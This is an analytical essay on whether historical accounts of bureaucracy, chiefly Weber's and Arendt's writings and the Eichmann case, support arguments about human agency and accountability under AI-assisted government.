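# Bureaucracy, Optimisation and the Loss of Human Agency: Historical Analogies in Arguments about Technocratic Government

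## What is being compared, and what makes such a comparison a good argument?

Critics of modern government have argued for more than a century that an administration can become so orderly and effective that the people who live under it lose their say in it. Max Weber, the German sociologist, gave the argument its best-known early form. Later writers aimed it at economic planners, at city builders and at psychologists who hoped to manage behaviour, and some now aim it at governments that use artificial intelligence (AI). In most versions, the critic describes an episode or institution from the past, identifies what people lost, and warns that people will lose the same thing under a newer way of governing.

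*Nobody's Decision* (Heidelberg, 2026) is a recent example. Roy Heidelberg, who writes on public administration, argues that modern societies demanded more order and control than human minds could supply, and that AI came out of the search for something that could supply it, rather than simply as a novelty of computer science. The argument relies mainly on Herbert Simon, an early AI researcher who also studied how organisations make decisions. Heidelberg concludes that AI is already part of the machinery of control, so regulators will need AI to regulate AI, and each attempt will deepen their dependence on it. Heidelberg calls this "iatrogenic", a medical word for an illness caused by treatment.

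Others use the comparison to make a hopeful case. Nick Caputo, a scholar of AI governance, has sketched a bureaucratic future for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The economist James Broughel thinks the sketch is too optimistic. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026), he warns that agencies with unchanged incentives may use AI to produce better-looking justifications without making better decisions. A likeness between AI and bureaucracy therefore supports no lesson by itself. The lesson depends on which feature of bureaucracy caused the harm or good, and on whether AI-assisted government shares it.

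### The terms

Technocracy means government in which experts decide by technical criteria and citizens or elected politicians have little say. Van der Meer and Dijkstra (2022), in *An unbound Prometheus*, credit the word to the engineer William Henry Smyth, who used it approvingly in 1919 for rule by the people, carried out by scientists and engineers as their servants. They also find the word vague and suspect that this is part of its appeal. The economist Glen Weyl (2019) uses it more pointedly in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, where technocrats want experts with formal training to "optimize" social outcomes while the public judges only the final results. His essay led to a dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, where one participant observed that both sides thought they were using the word as the political scientist James C. Scott does, yet they could not agree on what it covered. It helps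 to ask who has the last word. An economist who advises a finance minister is not running a technocracy, but a board of economists whose decisions no minister or voter can overturn comes much closer.

Bureaucracy means administration by appointed officials with fixed duties, written rules, files and a hierarchy. Both states and companies have bureaucracies. A bureaucracy need not be technocratic, since a tax office can collect whatever taxes an elected parliament has chosen.

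Optimisation means choosing whatever action scores highest on a stated measure of success. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) breaks the procedure into a set of decisions, an objective and some constraints, and points out that choosing each of these involves a value judgement. For example, a hospital might want the shortest average wait for ten patients. Under one schedule, all ten wait five days, for an average of 5. Under another, nine wait one day and the tenth waits forty, for an average of 4.9. Optimisation selects the second schedule, but the calculation doesn't show whether that is the right choice. The average is also a proxy measure, which the hospital tracks because its real goal, good care, is hard to measure. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, note that there is no established science of what governments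 should optimise for.

Accountability requires an identifiable person to explain a decision to others who can correct or punish it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives the standard analysis: an actor owes an explanation to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, an agency that publishes the full workings of its software becomes more transparent, but it is accountable only if a court, parliament or auditor can act on that information.

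Human agency, finally, is people's ability to understand, influence, refuse or reverse what others do to them or in their name.

### Three losses

At least three groups can lose human agency, and one can lose it when the others do not, though writers often speak of the loss as if only one group suffered it.

People can lose the power to contest decisions made about them. Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, points out that governments increasingly use algorithms for tasks ranging from allocating welfare benefits to assessing asylum applications. Officials may use an algorithm to help them decide or hand the decision over to it. A rejected applicant may be unable to find out why, or may learn the reason but find nobody with the authority to change the result.

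An official can lose discretion, the freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. Whether that loss matters to anyone else depends on how officials were using their discretion. A clerk can use it to bend a deadline for a grieving widow or for friends. Officials can also use it to resist their superiors. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, treats bureaucrats who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate as a quiet protection for democracy.

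The electorate can lose control of the state's aims, as Weber feared. In *Bureaucrats rule the world, not leaders*, Berkovski briefly explains that officials have professional training and the knowledge that builds up in their files, and they keep both secret, so a leader knows only what the officials pass on. Every applicant in such a state might have perfect rights of appeal while nobody outside the ministries could change what the ministries were for.

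A single reform can increase the agency of some groups and reduce that of others. Suppose a newly elected government gives benefit offices software that applies its new rules to the letter. Voters get what they voted for sooner than before, but officials lose their discretion. Applicants may gain or lose, depending mostly on whether someone with the power to change decisions hears their appeals. A historical case in which officials lost their discretion is therefore weak evidence that voters will lose control of the state.

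### Analogy and continuity

Saying that AI-assisted government is "like" the administration of the past can mean either that the two resemble each other in a way that matters (an analogy claim) or that AI-assisted government is the next stage of the same thing (a continuity claim).

Heidelberg makes a continuity claim, most sharply in an earlier chapter, *What's old is new* (2024), which asserts of AI that "it perfects bureaucracy" and denies that it frees society from bureaucracy. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a milder continuity claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They place AI in a line of "social technologies", such as markets and bureaucracies, that compress a complicated world into summaries people can act on. They expect AI to ease some old problems, worsen others and create new ones. They also stress a break in this continuity. Simon and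 other pioneers expected to build orderly systems of symbols and rules, but today's language models are messy statistical models that do better in common situations than in rare ones. *How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view to Heidelberg's and finds a contradiction between bureaucracy and technology.

An analogy doesn't require a historical link, so we could learn something about a modern ministry from the court of a Chinese emperor. To support a claim of continuity, we have to show that particular people, institutions, aims or methods passed from the older thing to the newer one. Simon's double career is evidence of that kind, but one career is weak evidence for a claim about why a whole technology arose.

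Evidence that one thing descends from another also doesn't establish which features it inherited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how archaeologists interpret ancient rock art by comparing the motifs of the contemporary San people with those of the San's own ancestors, and also with the rock art of ancient Europe. The ancestral link supports the comparison only to the extent that the custom stayed stable in between. Similarly, AI might have grown out of bureaucracy without keeping the feature that did the damage.

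### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case (the source) with a new one (the target). The two are alike in some known respects, so a further feature of the source plausibly belongs to the target too. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), two situations are analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, whether or not the things in them look alike. A filing clerk looks nothing like a data centre, but this does not weaken the analogy if both stand in the same relation to the person whose claim they reject.

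In work published in 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy as a table with one column for each case, using some terms borrowed from John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy lists the known similarities, the negative analogy lists the known differences, and the neutral analogy covers features of the source that may or may not recur in the target. If a welfare office is compared with a welfare algorithm, the positive analogy includes the fact that both apply general rules to very many people. The negative analogy includes the fact that a clerk, unlike an algorithm, can refuse an order and can go to prison for taking bribes. The point in dispute is usually whether complaints reach anyone with power, which belongs to the neutral analogy until somebody finds out.

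The effect of a similarity on an argument depends on its connection with the conclusion, so counting similarities and differences is not enough to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with an example about life on Mars. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold works against life, so this extra similarity weakens the case for life.

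Hesse tried to capture that connection with two conditions. Within the source, the known likenesses must be causally related to the feature that the argument projects onto the target. The target must also not lack any property that is essential to how the source works. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but for Hesse the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Critics find both conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed, correctly, that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause that linked this property to the other twelve. Franklin could test his guess by experiment, but nobody can rerun the history of a state, so it is hard to give up the demand for a cause in arguments about government.

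Paul Bartha's 2010 account repairs Hesse's by starting from the conclusion. It also has two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the feature that the argument projects. The second, potential for generalisation, requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. Whether a difference is critical depends only on that connection. For example, the fact that software keeps perfect copies matters a great deal if clerks harmed applicants by losing their files, but hardly at all if they did so by ignoring appeals.

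Even an argument that meets both conditions may show only that a danger deserves investigation, not that it is likely. The first conclusion is usually weaker, and critics of technocracy do not always say which one they mean.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a course on the uses of history to future officials at Harvard and turned it into a book, *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised that before anyone discusses what to do, the staff should list what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed, then write out the similarities and differences between the present and whatever past event people keep mentioning. According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), May wanted more discussion if the group could not name at least three of each.

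In the swine flu scare of 1976, such a list could have separated what was known from what was presumed. The virus infected a small group of soldiers at Fort Dix, and officials judged it similar to the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19. The United States government set out to immunise the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, as Literal's *The Swine Flu Affair* page records, and the disease never reappeared. That outcome does not prove the precaution foolish. But officials knew only of the infections and presumed a repeat of 1918, and the case for mass vaccination relied heavily on that comparison.

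### Four tests

Put together, these accounts yield four questions to ask of any historical argument about government:

1. Did the past event happen as the critic tells it?
2. Did the mechanism that the critic names cause the loss?
3. Is that mechanism present in the new case?
4. Does any difference between the two cases cancel it?

The first comes from Neustadt and May, who separate what is known from what is presumed. The second is Bartha's prior association, and the third and fourth together cover his potential for generalisation. The third needs care because a mechanism can return in a new form. Weyl, who argues at length from technocracy's past failures, concedes that "the precise failure modes of the past will not emerge" again, and thinks critics often err by accusing today's experts of exactly the same mistakes as their predecessors.

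An invented town, Eastmere, illustrates these tests. In 1962 Eastmere's welfare office gave heating grants at the discretion of visiting officers. It then replaced their judgement with a points card that scored each household on age, income and number of rooms. Local people remember that the card left sick people in cold homes and that complaining was useless. The council now proposes to have an AI system decide the grants, and a critic warns that this would bring back the points card.

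On the first test, the office's ledgers show that the number of grants rose after 1962, so the memory of mass refusals is wrong. But complaints that led to a changed decision fell from sixty a year to four, so people did lose the power to contest decisions.

The council minutes show that Eastmere abolished its appeals committee to save money in the same month that it introduced the card. The neighbouring town of Westmere adopted an identical card but kept its committee, and complaints there continued to succeed at about the old rate. This suggests that the loss of the committee, rather than the card, caused the fall in successful complaints in Eastmere. The card did take away officers' discretion in both towns, so a critic concerned about discretion could still object to it.

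For the third test, the critic checks how the new proposal handles appeals and finds that complaints will go to a contractor's help desk, which can correct a misspelt name but cannot change a decision. The mechanism is present, but it lies in the contract, not in the AI. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson defend a general version of this point in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025). They argue that responsibility need not be lost when a bureaucracy uses AI, and that when it is lost, the cause is design decisions in the technology and in the institution that uses it.

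Two differences come up under the fourth test. The first is that the AI system can read a doctor's letter, whereas the card had no box for illness. That may well produce fairer grants, but it doesn't weaken the critic's argument, because a rejected applicant still has nobody to appeal to. The second is a national law, passed since the 1960s, that lets applicants take a refusal to an independent tribunal. The critic's argument fails if the tribunal hears cases within a fortnight, but largely stands if it takes fourteen months, because an applicant will spend a winter without heating before the hearing.

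The critic might add that the AI system descends directly from the card, because the contractor trained it on decades of card decisions. That would be a continuity claim, and checking the training data could confirm it. If true, it would give the town a reason to expect the old pattern of awards, including the neglect of illness. It would have no bearing on the appeals committee, and neither the card nor the committee is evidence about whether Eastmere's voters control what their council is trying to do.

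## Why did Max Weber think efficient administration would trap people?

During the First World War, Max Weber was occupied with who directs a state in which trained officials do nearly all the work, a question close to whether voters control what their government is trying to do. Weber came from a family of officials and thought Germany's civil service was the most honest and intelligent in the world. He expected such officials to work so well that people would come to depend on them for almost everything, and he feared that people would then be unable to direct them or manage without them.

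Weber described bureaucracy most fully in *Economy and Society*, which his widow published after he died in 1920. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that his model is an "ideal type", a deliberately one-sided picture that scholars compare with real cases. It neither describes the German administration of his day nor recommends a way to run an office. Officials in the model have fixed duties, written rules and a hierarchy. They win their posts through qualifications, work full time for a salary, and own neither the post nor the equipment that goes with it. People obey them because they believe the rules are legal. Weber contrasted this with obedience to tradition and to a "charismatic" leader, whose followers believe the leader has exceptional gifts.

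### From efficiency to dependence

Weber argued that trained officials are faster and more precise than the people who governed before them. Those were often local gentlemen who administered in their spare time, committees that had to compromise before they could act, or royal favourites who treated an office as a source of income. For complicated work, trained officials are often cheaper than even unpaid gentlemen, because they do one kind of task constantly and can look up in the files what the office did last time. They are also predictable, which matters to a company deciding whether to build a factory.

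Every large organisation therefore has a reason to copy the method, and Weber saw armies, churches, political parties and companies all doing so. He called the wider trend rationalisation, the spread of calculation, rules and specialist training through social life. Even people who disliked officials contributed to this trend. Citizens who demanded equal treatment needed officials to apply the same rules to everybody. In the wartime essays collected in his *Political Writings*, Weber mocked authors who hoped for a "cooperative economy", because he thought they would get more bureaucracy whatever they intended.

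Once specialised offices run a country's railways, pensions and food supply, people depend on them because nobody else knows how to do the work. Even a revolutionary government needs the same clerks immediately after taking power. By Weber's time, France had changed its rulers repeatedly since Napoleon but kept much the same administration. Weber claimed there was no recorded case of a bureaucracy disappearing after it had achieved sole dominance, except when the whole culture around it disappeared too. His examples were China, Egypt, the later Roman Empire and Byzantium. He expected modern bureaucracy to be even harder to remove because its officials are specialists, whereas Chinese mandarins were gentlemen with a literary education.

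Weber recognised that being indispensable does not in itself give officials power, since slave-owning societies depended on slaves who had none. Dependence on officials makes them hard to remove, but Weber thought their power also came from the knowledge they keep secret, which makes them hard to direct. Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, and by Weber's account they came to nothing because officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

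### The Vienna debate of 1909

Weber made this argument to a hostile audience in Vienna in 1909, at a conference of the Association for Social Policy, a society of scholars who favoured social reform. His main opponent was the economist Adolf Wagner, who wanted the state to own much more of the economy. *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"* (1909) gives the central passage of the speech in English, and *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909* also includes the audience's interruptions.

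Weber began by agreeing that bureaucracy is as superior to other kinds of administration as machine tools are to handwork, and that nobody could stop its advance. He then reminded Wagner's generation that in the 1870s they had stood almost alone against people who judged industry purely by its technical results. He told them they were now applauding machine-like administration in government.

Weber objected to what bureaucracy does to the people in it. He argued that a modern firm calculates each worker's performance, so the worker becomes a small cog, begins to feel like one, and wonders only how to become a bigger one. He thought the nearest precedent was ancient Egypt, where minor officials filled every level of the state, and he expected the modern version to work the same way with better technique. He dreaded a world of people who need order and become "nervous and cowardly" whenever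 it wavers. He said it was pointless to ask how to change this development and asked instead what could be set against it to keep at least part of humanity free, but in Vienna he offered no answer.

Weber disagreed with the many listeners who assumed that the state would treat workers better than a private owner does. He said that an official who runs a mine has the same daily quarrels with the workers and soon sees them as an employer would. He would do so himself, he said, and as a true bureaucrat he would claim to know better than "these blockheads" what was good for them. When he added that conditions in the state's mines were already the worst of all, someone shouted "Come, come!" He gave no figures, so the speech is weak evidence about the mines. But the change in outlook he described is believable, and it could happen to well-meaning officials.

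Weber also asked why France and America had gained more power in the world than Germany, even though their officials were partly corrupt and Germany's were upright. The comparison proves little, since those countries differed from Germany in far more than their civil services, but it shows that he already distinguished good administration from good political direction.

### The living machine

That distinction became central to "Parliament and Government in Germany under a New Political Order", which Weber published in 1918. There he calls a lifeless machine "congealed spirit" because it holds somebody's past thinking in fixed form. Factory workers have to keep to the machine's pace even though its designer is absent. An office, which Weber calls a living machine, does the same with people as its parts. Its regulations, divisions of work and chain of command hold earlier decisions about how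 to act, and these determine each official's daily work. Together, he wrote, the two machines are building the "housing" of a future serfdom, in which people may be as powerless as the slaves of ancient Egypt.

Weber prophesied that people might have to submit in this way if they decided that good administration, in the purely technical sense, was the only value that mattered in running their affairs. Herbert Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas later built their own criticisms of technocracy around a similar worry.

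The essay also argues that it matters who owns the offices. Weber saw little difference between the daily life of a clerk on the state railways and that of a clerk in a large private company, except that the state's clerk was less free. An employee in dispute with a company can seek help from the state, which sometimes has an interest in opposing the company, but an employee in dispute with the state has no other authority to turn to. If the state took over all private business, the two hierarchies would merge and stop checking each other. On this argument, people lose the power to contest decisions when no rival authority remains, regardless of how many rules there are.

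### A cage or a shell?

The phrase "iron cage" comes from Talcott Parsons's 1930 translation of an earlier work, *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, and appears in neither of these texts. In that work, Weber argues that the Puritans chose disciplined work as a religious calling and so helped to build an economy that now forces everyone to work that way. The Puritan writer Richard Baxter had said that care for possessions should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak. Weber wrote that fate had turned the cloak into a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which Parsons translated as "iron cage". Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, argues that "shell as hard as steel" is closer to the German.

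The difference matters because a prisoner in a cage is still the same person and could walk away if somebody opened the door, whereas a shell is part of the animal that lives in it. Baehr concludes that Weber feared a change in people themselves, as well as a limit on what they could do. Steel fits this reading better than iron, since people manufacture it. Parsons may have taken his cage from John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, in which a sinner sits in one in despair, though Parsons's two later accounts of the choice are inconsistent. Weber modelled the people at the end of his book on Friedrich Nietzsche's "last men" who, unlike Bunyan's sinner, are comfortable, mediocre and very pleased with themselves.

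Baehr also considers "iron cage of bureaucracy" a misattribution, because the passage concerns the capitalist economy. The passage is still connected to bureaucracy, since Weber also uses *Gehäuse* for the "housing" of future serfdom. Weber's complaint in Vienna about people who cannot bear disorder supports Baehr's reading too.

That reading, however, makes Weber harder to refute. If misery shows that people are in a cage and contentment shows that they have grown a shell, no mood could count against him. People's actions are a better test. Berkovski recalls Weber's early research on farm labourers in East Prussia, who had the most secure material position in Germany but were still leaving the great estates because they didn't want their children to serve a master. To support the stronger claim that people are remade, one would have to show that such departures become rarer as administration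 improves, and Weber's essays do not show that.

Scholars also disagree about whose loss troubled Weber. The sociologist Richard Swedberg thinks the image is about the suffering of industrial workers. Baehr thinks Weber spoke as a member of an educated elite and cared more about whether society could still produce outstanding people. If Baehr is right, critics who use Weber to defend an ordinary applicant's right to contest a decision borrow his account of how power works and add their own reasons to care about it.

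### Weber's remedy and Berkovski's objection

Weber wanted politicians to set the bureaucracy's aims, though he didn't propose to abolish or shrink it, because he thought officials and politicians have different kinds of responsibility. In his view, officials should object to a mistaken order but, if their superior insists, carry it out as if it matched their own convictions. A politician who did the same would deserve contempt, because a politician must fight for a cause and resign rather than abandon it. Weber believed that since Bismarck's fall in 1890, Germany had put people with the outlook of officials in charge of the state, and that they had failed at politics.

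The Kaiser could not correct his officials. He was no expert, and without a strong parliament he had to check their work by reading other officials' reports, so that, as Weber put it, "everything goes round in circles". Weber wanted parliament to provide an independent check. Its committees would gain a right of enquiry, allowing them to question officials and outside experts under oath, read the files and inspect things on the spot. He didn't expect them to use it often, because ministers who knew that a committee could open the files would usually explain themselves without being forced.

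A parliament of this kind would also produce leaders. Years of committee work would teach politicians how the administration worked, and the prospect of real power would attract ambitious people, who in Germany were going into industry instead. Weber also wanted to repeal the constitutional rule that in practice made party leaders give up their seats in the national parliament if they joined the government.

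In his 2026 essay, Berkovski argues that the leader is a fantasy. A charismatic prophet creates new aims and gathers followers around them, but a candidate wins an election by voicing preferences that voters already hold. The leader also cannot check the officials without relying on other officials or on a party machine with its own bureaucracy. If that apparatus does the checking, the leader's personal gifts add nothing. Berkovski thinks that elections are useful for removing a bad leader peacefully, but that real control has to come from officials who check one another.

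Berkovski's example is the German decision of January 1917 to let submarines sink merchant ships without restriction. The navy promised that this would defeat Britain. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg used trade figures and diplomatic reports to predict, correctly, that Britain would adapt and America would join the war. The High Command sided with the navy, and the Kaiser gave way.

The case doesn't fit the objection very well. The Kaiser heard the right answer and chose the wrong one, so he was not short of information. Officials did check one another, as Berkovski recommends, but somebody still had to decide between them. The Kaiser had also inherited his position and faced a parliament with no right of enquiry, so the episode illustrates the problem Weber described more than it tests his solution.

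Berkovski's argument is stronger against a leader acting alone than against a parliament that can demand the files. Weber designed the right of enquiry so that politicians could learn the facts without relying on officials' goodwill. This right would not remove the difficulty, since officials write the files and a committee has to know what to ask for. Weber conceded that a trained official always has an advantage over the minister in running a department, in England as much as in Germany.

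### The case for impersonal rules

Weber's work also contains a defence of bureaucracy, which the sociologist Paul du Gay has developed. *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (du Gay, 2000) argues that the "bureaucratic ethos" supports social order and good government in liberal democracies. In Weber's account, an official owes loyalty to the office, whereas a vassal owed it to a lord. The official must decide each case "without regard for persons". Though this may sound cold, under older forms of rule the outcome could depend on whether the person in charge liked the applicant, knew the family or expected a gift.

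Du Gay (2020), in *The Bureaucratic Vocation*, calls this impersonality a moral achievement that takes training and self-control, and argues that it makes people freer because they can plan their own lives when they can predict what the state will do. A right is also worth little unless some office will enforce it for a stranger as readily as for a friend. Du Gay rejects the idea that Weber thought bureaucracy inherently leads to an iron cage. On this reading, Weber warned of future serfdom to rouse people against a particular mistake, letting officials do the work of politicians.

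Du Gay supports the argument with cases in which governments pushed impersonal procedure aside. The historian Jane Caplan found that the Nazis attacked the German civil service and its rules rather than just exploiting them. In Oldenburg, where the Nazis came to power in 1932, they froze most appointments, forced some officials to retire and replaced them with party members. After 1933 they did the same across Germany and required officials to be loyal to Hitler personally, as a vassal is to a lord. A much milder case is Tony Blair's "sofa government" in Britain, in which a small circle settled important business informally. The Butler Report, an official inquiry into the intelligence used before the Iraq war, sharply criticised this practice.

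These cases are good evidence that people can lose protection when rulers discard procedure, but not that procedure protects people from a bad rule. An official who carries out a mistaken order as if they agreed with it will also apply an unjust law impartially, a problem that Hannah Arendt later treated as central. Weber also thought that formal equality before the law did little for people without property, who wanted the state to make up for their disadvantages. Du Gay's defence is compatible with much of Weber's fear, because the habits that stop officials from doing favours also make the organisation reliable enough for everyone to depend on.

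### What he saw and what he predicted

Weber observed some of this directly. The German parliament had no right of enquiry, and he had watched its parties bargain for minor appointments because they could not get the major ones. But he was describing only one country, and he was campaigning to reform it.

Weber's prediction that bureaucracy would spread has held up well. Peter Levine, in *was Weber wrong about bureaucracy?*, points out that companies, charities and state agencies now use the same software to produce much the same organisation charts and performance indicators. Levine is less sure that bureaucracy is efficient. People now associate it with waste, so Weber may have been right about the Germany of his time but wrong to generalise. That association doesn't measure efficiency, however, and Weber was comparing officials with part-time gentlemen and royal favourites, who may well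 have been worse. His model can't settle the question either, because it is an ideal type, defined as precise and fast. Even if Weber was wrong about efficiency, the later steps of the argument could still hold, since people can depend on a wasteful office as completely as on an efficient one.

Weber's claim that bureaucracy is inescapable has less evidence to support it. He relied on a handful of ancient cases, which he admitted differed from modern administration. He also allowed an exception for cases where "the whole culture disappeared", which is vague enough to cover almost any counterexample. *Economy and Society* is more cautious than his speeches and essays, and leaves open whether the power of officials is growing everywhere.

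Weber also made a bolder claim, that the power of trained officials is "absolutely unbreakable" once they have begun to rule. The Nazi takeover is evidence against this. Many German civil servants objected to the breach of normal procedure, but the party overrode them within a few years. Weber said elsewhere that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it, so an invading army need only replace the people at the top. That claim has held up better, but it exposes a problem with his remedy. He wanted strong leaders because he feared officials whom nobody controlled, yet a strong leader can also take control of the officials and use them against everyone else. A parliament that can inspect the officials' files offers some protection against both dangers, whereas a strong leader without such a parliament makes this abuse more likely.

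## Who answers for a decision that no single official made?

The parliamentary committee that Weber wanted could question officials under oath, but it would first have to know which ones to call. One office may draft a rule, another approve it and a third apply it, so each official can honestly deny having made the decision. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought this could leave citizens with nobody to hold responsible. Later writers have asked whether nobody makes such decisions, or whether complaints never reach the people who make them.

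### Rule by Nobody

Ancient Greek writers classified governments by who ruled: one person in a monarchy, a few in an oligarchy, the many in a democracy. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, added bureaucracy to the list. She called it "the rule by Nobody", because in her view power lies with an intricate system of offices, and no person or group answers for what it does. If tyranny means government that does not have to account for itself, she argued, bureaucracy must be the most tyrannical kind, because it has no ruler who could even be asked to explain its actions.

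Arendt called bureaucracy "a tyranny without a tyrant", a description that depends on her unusual idea of power. For her, people have power when they act together, and a government has power only while enough people support it. In a fully developed bureaucracy, citizens have nobody to argue with or put pressure on, so they lose the ability to act politically. Arendt thought officials lose it too, whereas Weber thought they gained power at everyone else's expense.

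In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt traced this way of governing partly to the European empires. One of her main examples was Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain from 1883 to 1907. Officially, Egyptian ministers governed and Cromer was only a consul-general, but in practice the ministers had to take British advice. Cromer liked that no treaty or statute fixed his powers. Arendt concluded that colonial administrators ruled in secret, and by decree instead of by law. In the 1969 essay she recalls the fear of a "boomerang effect", in which methods used on "subject races" abroad would come home until the English were the last subject race.

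Egypt supports only part of her argument. Egyptians could not hold Cromer to account, but they knew who ruled them. Their situation also differed from that of an applicant in Weber's bureaucracy, who may suffer because officials refuse to make an exception. Cromer's subjects suffered because he was not bound by rules. The boomerang argument claims continuity between colonial and British government, but the essay offers no evidence that particular officials or methods moved from the colonies to Britain.

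Arendt also thought that violence becomes more attractive as public life becomes more bureaucratic. She observed that people fly into a rage when they suspect that someone could change their situation and has not, but not at an earthquake or an incurable disease. Bureaucracy provokes this rage because people obviously made its rules, yet those subject to them can find nobody to persuade. Her evidence was the student revolts of the 1960s. Students in Eastern Europe were demanding free speech, while those in the West already had it and found that it no longer led to anything. She believed that both were rebelling against the ruling bureaucracy.

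One decade of revolts is weak evidence for this, especially since the students, as Arendt knew, were also angry about the Vietnam War and frightened of nuclear weapons. Her French example also counts somewhat against the claim. She credited the riots there with winning the most radical education reform since Napoleon. If she was right, somebody in France could have changed the system all along, and the students' problem was getting that person to act.

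### Eichmann and the cog

Adolf Eichmann was the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews from across Europe to ghettos and death camps. Israeli agents captured him in Argentina in 1960, and a court in Jerusalem tried him in 1961. He claimed to have been a mere cog who passed on orders. Writers often use his case as the extreme example of what administration can do to a person's conscience, so it matters whether his claim was true.

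In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt (1963) largely accepted Eichmann's account of his motives. She saw a man who talked in clichés, cared mostly about his career and could not imagine anyone else's point of view. She summed this up as the "banality of evil". The legal philosopher David Luban points out that the phrase appears only once in her text, and that she denied it was an explanation or a theory. Critics who treat it as a general law about bureaucracies therefore claim more than she did.

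Arendt rejected the defence that an official was only a cog in a machine. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she argued that a court tries a person, not a system, and that a functionary stands trial because a functionary is still a human being. The Harvard Crimson reported that, in a lecture on the subject that year, she also called the idea of collective German guilt a "whitewash" for the individuals who were really guilty. She denied that obedience exists in politics, reasoning that a child obeys, but an adult who carries out an order is supporting whoever gave it, and can stop. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014) contrasts this claim with the popular belief that she thought Eichmann a thoughtless puppet.

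This can be consistent with what she later wrote about rule by Nobody, although the two seem to contradict each other. A court can establish years afterwards what one official did, but that does not help people who need somebody to answer for a policy while it is in force.

Historians have since seriously undermined Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. In his 2004 biography, David Cesarani described a man who did not start out as a fanatic but became a willing and inventive organiser of genocide. In Vienna in 1938, Eichmann set up an office that worked like a conveyor belt, stripping Jews of their property and sending them out with an order to emigrate. Cesarani also noted that Arendt missed much of Eichmann's testimony.

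In Hungary in 1944, Eichmann's team and the Hungarian authorities deported about 437,000 Jews in less than two months. The Hungarian regent, Miklós Horthy, then halted the deportations and had one train turned back. A few days later, Eichmann's staff detained the leaders of Budapest's Jewish Council for a day so that they could not warn Horthy while the SS sent the prisoners from that train to Auschwitz. Eichmann would have had no reason to do this if he had only been passing on orders.

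Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on Eichmann's writings from Argentina and the transcripts of his conversations there with Willem Sassen, a former SS journalist. Eichmann insisted to Sassen that he had helped to think the policy through and had been no ordinary recipient of orders. He said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed 10.3 million Jews. Stangneth concluded that Eichmann was performing when he appeared as a dull clerk in Jerusalem. He had reasons to lie in both places, to impress the Nazis in Argentina and to avoid execution in Israel. But his conduct in Hungary fits what he told Sassen much better than what he told the court.

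In *The Banality of Evil* (2014), the historian Richard Wolin accuses Arendt of playing down the killers' criminal liability. That seems unfair, because she thought the court was right to hang Eichmann, though she was probably wrong about his motives.

The "cog" argument is stronger for the people around Eichmann. The deportations also needed clerks to compile lists and railway staff to draw up timetables, and many of them may have felt little hatred. In *Accountability sinks*, the software engineer Martin Sustrik quotes the historian Götz Aly's estimate that Germany would have had to imprison more than 300,000 people for life if it had applied today's standard of complicity in 1965. Nobody thought of jailing the secretary at the Wannsee Conference, where officials coordinated the genocide. When an organisation divides a crime into ordinary tasks, a few committed people can use the work of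 many others who don't share their commitment. This helps to explain how the killing reached such a scale, but it is not evidence that paperwork turns ordinary people into men like Eichmann.

### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980.

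Thompson thought that both usual solutions fail. One is to blame whoever is at the top. This is simple, but a minister may have known nothing about the decision, and subordinates who had a real choice escape blame. Leaders also learn to "take full responsibility" as a ritual, without facing any consequences. The other solution is to blame everyone involved, or the organisation as a whole, but then no individual has to answer. Arendt had made the same objection: "Where all are guilty, however, no one is."

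Thompson proposed judging officials individually, as persons rather than as holders of an office. Officials are responsible if the outcome depended partly on what they did or failed to do, and if neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses them. He then narrowed the excuses. Officials remain responsible even if somebody else would have done the same thing. Those who could not have foreseen a particular mistake may still be at fault if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Compulsion excuses people only if they would have suffered severely for refusing, which is a factual question that one can investigate. Sustrik notes, for example, that German soldiers who disobeyed unlawful orders faced surprisingly mild consequences.

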